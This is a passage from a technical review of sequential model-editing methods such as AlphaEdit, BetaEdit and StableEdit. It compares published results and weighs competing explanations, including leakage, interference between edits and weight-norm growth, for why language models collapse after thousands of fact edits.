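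EvoEdit's result is hard to explain by truncation. EvoEdit blocks the directions of earlier edits but does not correct the truncation it shares with AlphaEdit, so if truncation alone had ruined AlphaEdit's model, EvoEdit's should have suffered similar damage. EvoEdit might still leak less in total, for instance because less interference keeps its updates smaller, but Lyu and colleagues tracked the overlap with earlier edits, not leakage on ordinary text. They also tested general ability only up to 2,000 edits.

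### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

Liu and colleagues ran the harshest comparison, with one fact per update. After 300 edits, AlphaEdit and BetaEdit were almost equal on CounterFact, with efficacy of 97.3% and 96.8% on LLaMA3-8B. The differences appeared later. The table gives efficacy after 10,000 edits for five methods, all with history terms:

| Method | LLaMA3-8B, CounterFact | Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact | LLaMA3-8B, ZsRE | Qwen3-4B, ZsRE | GPT-J, ZsRE |
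|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87.5 |
| PMET | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 80.1 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 27.2 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 82.6 | 0 | 0 | 88.3 |
| BetaEdit | 73.2 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 96.6 | 92.1 | 92.5 |

BetaEdit, which penalises leakage, is the only method that avoided collapse in every column. Removing the penalty caused collapse on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which is the most direct evidence for the fourth premise.

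The other rows give mixed evidence. On ZsRE, MEMIT kept working on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-4B, where AlphaEdit failed. MEMIT penalises leakage and has no projector, so this result supports the idea that leakage matters but shows that projection is unnecessary, at least for these edits. On GPT-J, however, AlphaEdit reached 88.3% without a leakage penalty, while MEMIT scored zero with one. A leakage penalty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to survive 10,000 edits.

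The dataset matters as much as the method. MEMIT's efficacy on LLaMA3-8B was 93.2% on ZsRE and zero on CounterFact. The unedited model already gives many of ZsRE's true targets but almost never gives CounterFact's false ones, so CounterFact edits probably need larger residuals. Larger residuals mean larger updates, with more leakage and more interference with earlier edits, so the difference between the datasets does not favour either explanation.

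Liu and colleagues also plotted leakage, total weight change and MMLU for LLaMA3-8B over the 10,000 CounterFact edits. With BetaEdit, leakage and weight change both stayed comparatively low and the model kept its general abilities, which they take as support for their account. But because both were lower, the curves cannot show which one mattered. Almost anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with collapse in such a plot.

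Models edited with BetaEdit lost related knowledge even when they did not collapse. By the strict top-answer test, specificity on CounterFact fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% on LLaMA3-8B, and from 14.0% to 3.8% on Qwen3-4B, although MMLU stayed near 60 on both. Leakage is an average over ordinary text, so it can remain low even when editing badly damages knowledge of facts close to the edited ones.

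### Why batch size matters

AlphaEdit's efficacy on LLaMA3-8B was zero after 10,000 ZsRE edits made one at a time. Ma and colleagues got 86.1% after 20,000 ZsRE edits in batches of 100. The two papers' scores for the unedited model differ by no more than about one percentage point, so a difference in the test is unlikely to explain the gap.

RLEdit, which trains a separate network to produce the weight changes, shows the same contrast. In the BetaEdit paper, it scored 82.0% on LLaMA3-8B after 300 ZsRE edits made one at a time and zero after 5,000. Ma and colleagues report 91.1% after 20,000 edits made in batches.

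Batch size would make no difference to AlphaEdit if the keys and targets were fixed in advance, but the method computes each target using the current model. With 20,000 edits in batches of 100, it computes targets on 200 successive versions of the model, compared with 10,000 versions for the single edits. A slightly damaged model may need a larger residual, which causes more damage and makes the next residual larger still. Consistent with this explanation, Ma and colleagues found that the norm of AlphaEdit's individual updates grew steadily over 20,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B. The two papers may also have used different settings, and neither varied batch size alone.

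Leakage damages the model, the damage makes later updates larger, and larger updates leak more. This feedback could make leakage an important cause of collapse, but interference between edits could start the same cycle. Reducing any part of the cycle might delay collapse, which would explain why such different methods all increase the number of edits a model can withstand.

Large batches do not always prevent collapse. In the same experiments by Ma and colleagues, AlphaEdit scored only 6.4% on LLaMA3-8B after 20,000 edits from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. With Mistral-7B, it scored zero on all four datasets. FEVER claims are labeled as supported or refuted, so many edits probably share a target. Their residuals would then point in similar directions, which is when leaks add up fastest.

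### GPT-J and the missing measurements

GPT-J is the clearest exception to Liu and colleagues' account, since BetaEdit works almost as well on it without the leakage penalty. GPT-J might leak less than LLaMA3-8B, which would fit the account easily, or it might leak as much but be harmed less by it. In that case, one could not predict collapse from the amount of leakage without also knowing how sensitive the model is to it. The published leakage curves cover only LLaMA3-8B, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

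GPT-J is not robust in every setting. Ma and colleagues measured AlphaEdit's efficacy on GPT-J at 50.2% after 20,000 ZsRE edits and 1.9% after 20,000 FEVER edits. It also collapses quickly without a history term, as the full results of Liu and colleagues' comparison of subject keys with prompt keys show. These are the efficacy scores on CounterFact, where "last token" means the last token of the prompt:

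| Key and history | Qwen3-4B, 300 edits | GPT-J, 300 edits | LLaMA3-8B, 300 edits | Qwen3-4B, 2,000 edits | GPT-J, 2,000 edits | LLaMA3-8B, 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, no history | 22.4 | 38.7 | 26.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last token, with history | 50.8 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject token, no history | 82.4 | 96.0 | 79.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject token, with history | 98.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 95.6 |

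Every run that scored zero also ended with an MMLU score of 10.0. The bottom row exactly matches BetaEdit's scores at 300 edits on all three models, so the editor in this experiment was probably BetaEdit. If so, removing the history term made every model collapse within 2,000 edits, even with the leakage penalty still in place. GPT-J has not collapsed after 10,000 edits without the penalty, but it collapses before 2,000 without the history term.

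Total leakage may still have been high in the runs without history, because penalizing each update separately does not limit the sum of many updates that push in the same direction. Still, the result suggests that interference between edits is a more general cause of collapse than truncation, which seems to matter much more on some models than on others.

The last-token runs are a more extreme case of interference, because thousands of edits are meant to map nearly the same key to different values. A history term preserves the old values, which makes the new ones harder to write. The common words that end these prompts also appear throughout the preserved text, so an edit that changes the output on such a key must also disturb ordinary text, no matter how accurately the editor computes the null space.

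### Failures that have little to do with leakage

Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (3.8 billion) within 2,000 edits. On CounterFact, efficacy was 45.3% for Gemma 2 and 48.9% for Phi-3, both at chance. On ZsRE, Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 10.9% before editing to 0.4%, and Phi-3's fell from 2.2% to zero.

They attribute the Gemma 2 failure mainly to a normalisation step between the MLP's output and the rest of the model, which they think could undermine the preservation guarantee. But an exact guarantee would still hold, because if W returns the same output for a preserved key, normalising that output also gives the same result. Normalisation is more likely to interfere with the edit itself. The editor calculates its update as if W's output were added directly to the model's hidden state, but Gemma 2 rescales the output first. If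 this scales the output's entries from a typical size of about 10 to about 1, for example, only about a tenth of the intended change reaches the hidden state. An editor that keeps missing its targets may also keep making large updates, which could explain the damage to the model.

Phi-3's failure may come from a flaw in the test. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the unedited model assigned Paris a probability of 0.00014 and Berlin 0.00017, although it wrote fluent and accurate text in other checks. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's merged weight matrices disrupt the step that locates facts. But the token numbers they list for "Paris" begin with 29871, which in this family of tokenizers is a bare space. A model that writes the space and the word as a single token would almost never produce a bare space first, so any city's name would score close to zero. Under either explanation,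 these two failures are little evidence of whether leakage causes collapse in models that AlphaEdit can edit.

### Total weight change

Besides leakage, Liu and colleagues describe large total weight changes as a cause of lost general ability, and their theorem about history-aware editing concerns the norm of the total change. The two explanations overlap because leakage is at most √ε times this norm. They differ over large changes in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, which are dangerous only if the norm itself matters.

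The norm of the change cannot fully explain the collapse, because a change along a direction that no text uses has no effect on the model, however large it is. The norm could still predict collapse better than measured leakage does if the preserved keys are a poor sample, since a large change is more likely to alter the model's behavior on text that the sample missed.

A direct test would add random weight changes to one copy of an unedited LLaMA3-8B, causing as much leakage as 5,000 AlphaEdit edits. A second copy would get equally large changes confined to the least used directions, where they would leak far less. If only the first copy lost its general abilities, leakage would be the better explanation. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

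### The arrangement of the weights

In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) propose that collapse depends on how evenly the rows of W point in different directions. They scale each row to length one, which places it on a sphere, and add up an inverse power of the distance between every pair of rows. This sum, the hyperspherical energy, rises when rows bunch together.

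They applied 5,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100, using six methods. Most methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits, and drops in performance coincided with rapid changes in energy. AlphaEdit lasted longest and kept the energy most stable. But performance and energy both change as edits accumulate, so their correlation does not show that one causes the other. The leakage curves have the same weakness.

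Liu, Gu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in outputs on preserved keys:

‖ΔK₀‖ ≥ (change in energy / K)²

where K is a constant that depends on the original weights. The left side is leakage, so the theorem treats a change in energy as a sign that the model must have leaked. On that reading, the energy account supports the leakage account and does not compete with it.

The bound assumes orthonormal inputs, however, and fails if the inputs do not span the whole space. Suppose W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and every preserved key lies on the horizontal axis. Adding (0, 0.1) to the second row brings the two rows closer together and raises the energy without changing any preserved output. Null-space editing relies on directions like this one, along which preserved keys have little or no component. The theorem is therefore of little use for judging the updates that AlphaEdit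 makes.

Their method, SPHERE, weakens the part of each update that lies along the directions to which W responds most strongly. Like LOKI, it derives its projector from the weights instead of the keys. They report that it improved editing scores by an average of 16.41% over the best baseline, AlphaEdit. The improvement is evidence that restricting updates helps, but SPHERE could work by stabilising the energy, reducing leakage, or making the updates smaller.

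### Distortion from the covariance matrix

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that the second-moment matrix C can itself do harm. Its inverse stretches the parts of a key that lie along rarely used directions, so a small difference between two phrasings of the same question can produce a large difference in the output.

They tested this on 200 cases from a dataset that edits several facts about the same subject, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Keys for different phrasings of the same fact were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, but rephrasing still shifted the update's effect on the output by about 26.1 on average. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4. They also added noise to the target values to measure how large a disturbance an edit could tolerate. The limit was about 23.3 when the editor fitted several facts about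 a subject together. The shift with C exceeded this limit, which they offer as the reason such edits often fail when a user rephrases the question.

The tolerance for isolated facts was 92.9, far above a shift of 26.1. CounterFact and ZsRE edit a different subject each time, so this mechanism probably contributes little to the collapses in the long runs. Liu, Si and colleagues studied generalization after a batch of edits and did not test long sequences.

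They also claim that C is redundant, because keys for different subjects are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.04. Their edits preserved unrelated answers nearly as well without it. But a small overlap can matter after thousands of edits, and subjects' names make up only part of ordinary text. In the BetaEdit ablation on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-4B, a penalty based on C appears essential in long runs. The distortion is better understood as a side effect of controlling leakage, because relying on rarely used directions protects the sampled text but makes an edit more sensitive to its wording.

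### Normalised updates

The gradient-normalising methods that Ma and colleagues studied last much longer than AlphaEdit without protecting any preserved keys. They compute each update by ridge regression, with no projector, no leakage penalty and no history of earlier keys. Ma and colleagues' version, StableEdit, adds warm-up edits and a fuller normalisation that also removes correlations between the gradient's entries.

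After 500,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B from WikiBigEdit, a dataset built from real changes to Wikidata, StableEdit's efficacy was 72.4%, up from 24.9% before editing. In a separate run of up to 30,000 edits, the model's scores on five general language tasks stayed close to their original values. Successive updates to GPT-J were nearly perpendicular, and the norm of the updates to LLaMA3-8B stayed bounded.

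In one of Ma and colleagues' ablations, removing normalisation from StableEdit left Mistral-7B almost unchanged, because the updates became too small to have any effect. Efficacy fell from 78.9% to 39.13%, compared with 39.14% for the unedited model, and the generalisation and specificity scores were just as close to their original values. Ma and colleagues conclude that normalisation prevents collapse, but the model did not collapse without it in this test.

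Ma and colleagues' theory also assumes that the drift in the gradient statistics shrinks. The bounded updates it derives limit the drift at each step but don't guarantee that it shrinks. They do report that the drift fell quickly in their experiments, which makes the assumption plausible for those runs.

StableEdit's long runs still seriously challenge the narrower claim about truncation, because they show that a model can survive half a million edits without explicit control of leakage. If updates are nearly perpendicular and limited in size, the total change grows roughly as the square root of their number, which might keep leakage low. Ma and colleagues did not measure leakage, so it is possible that StableEdit leaks considerably and the models tolerate it.
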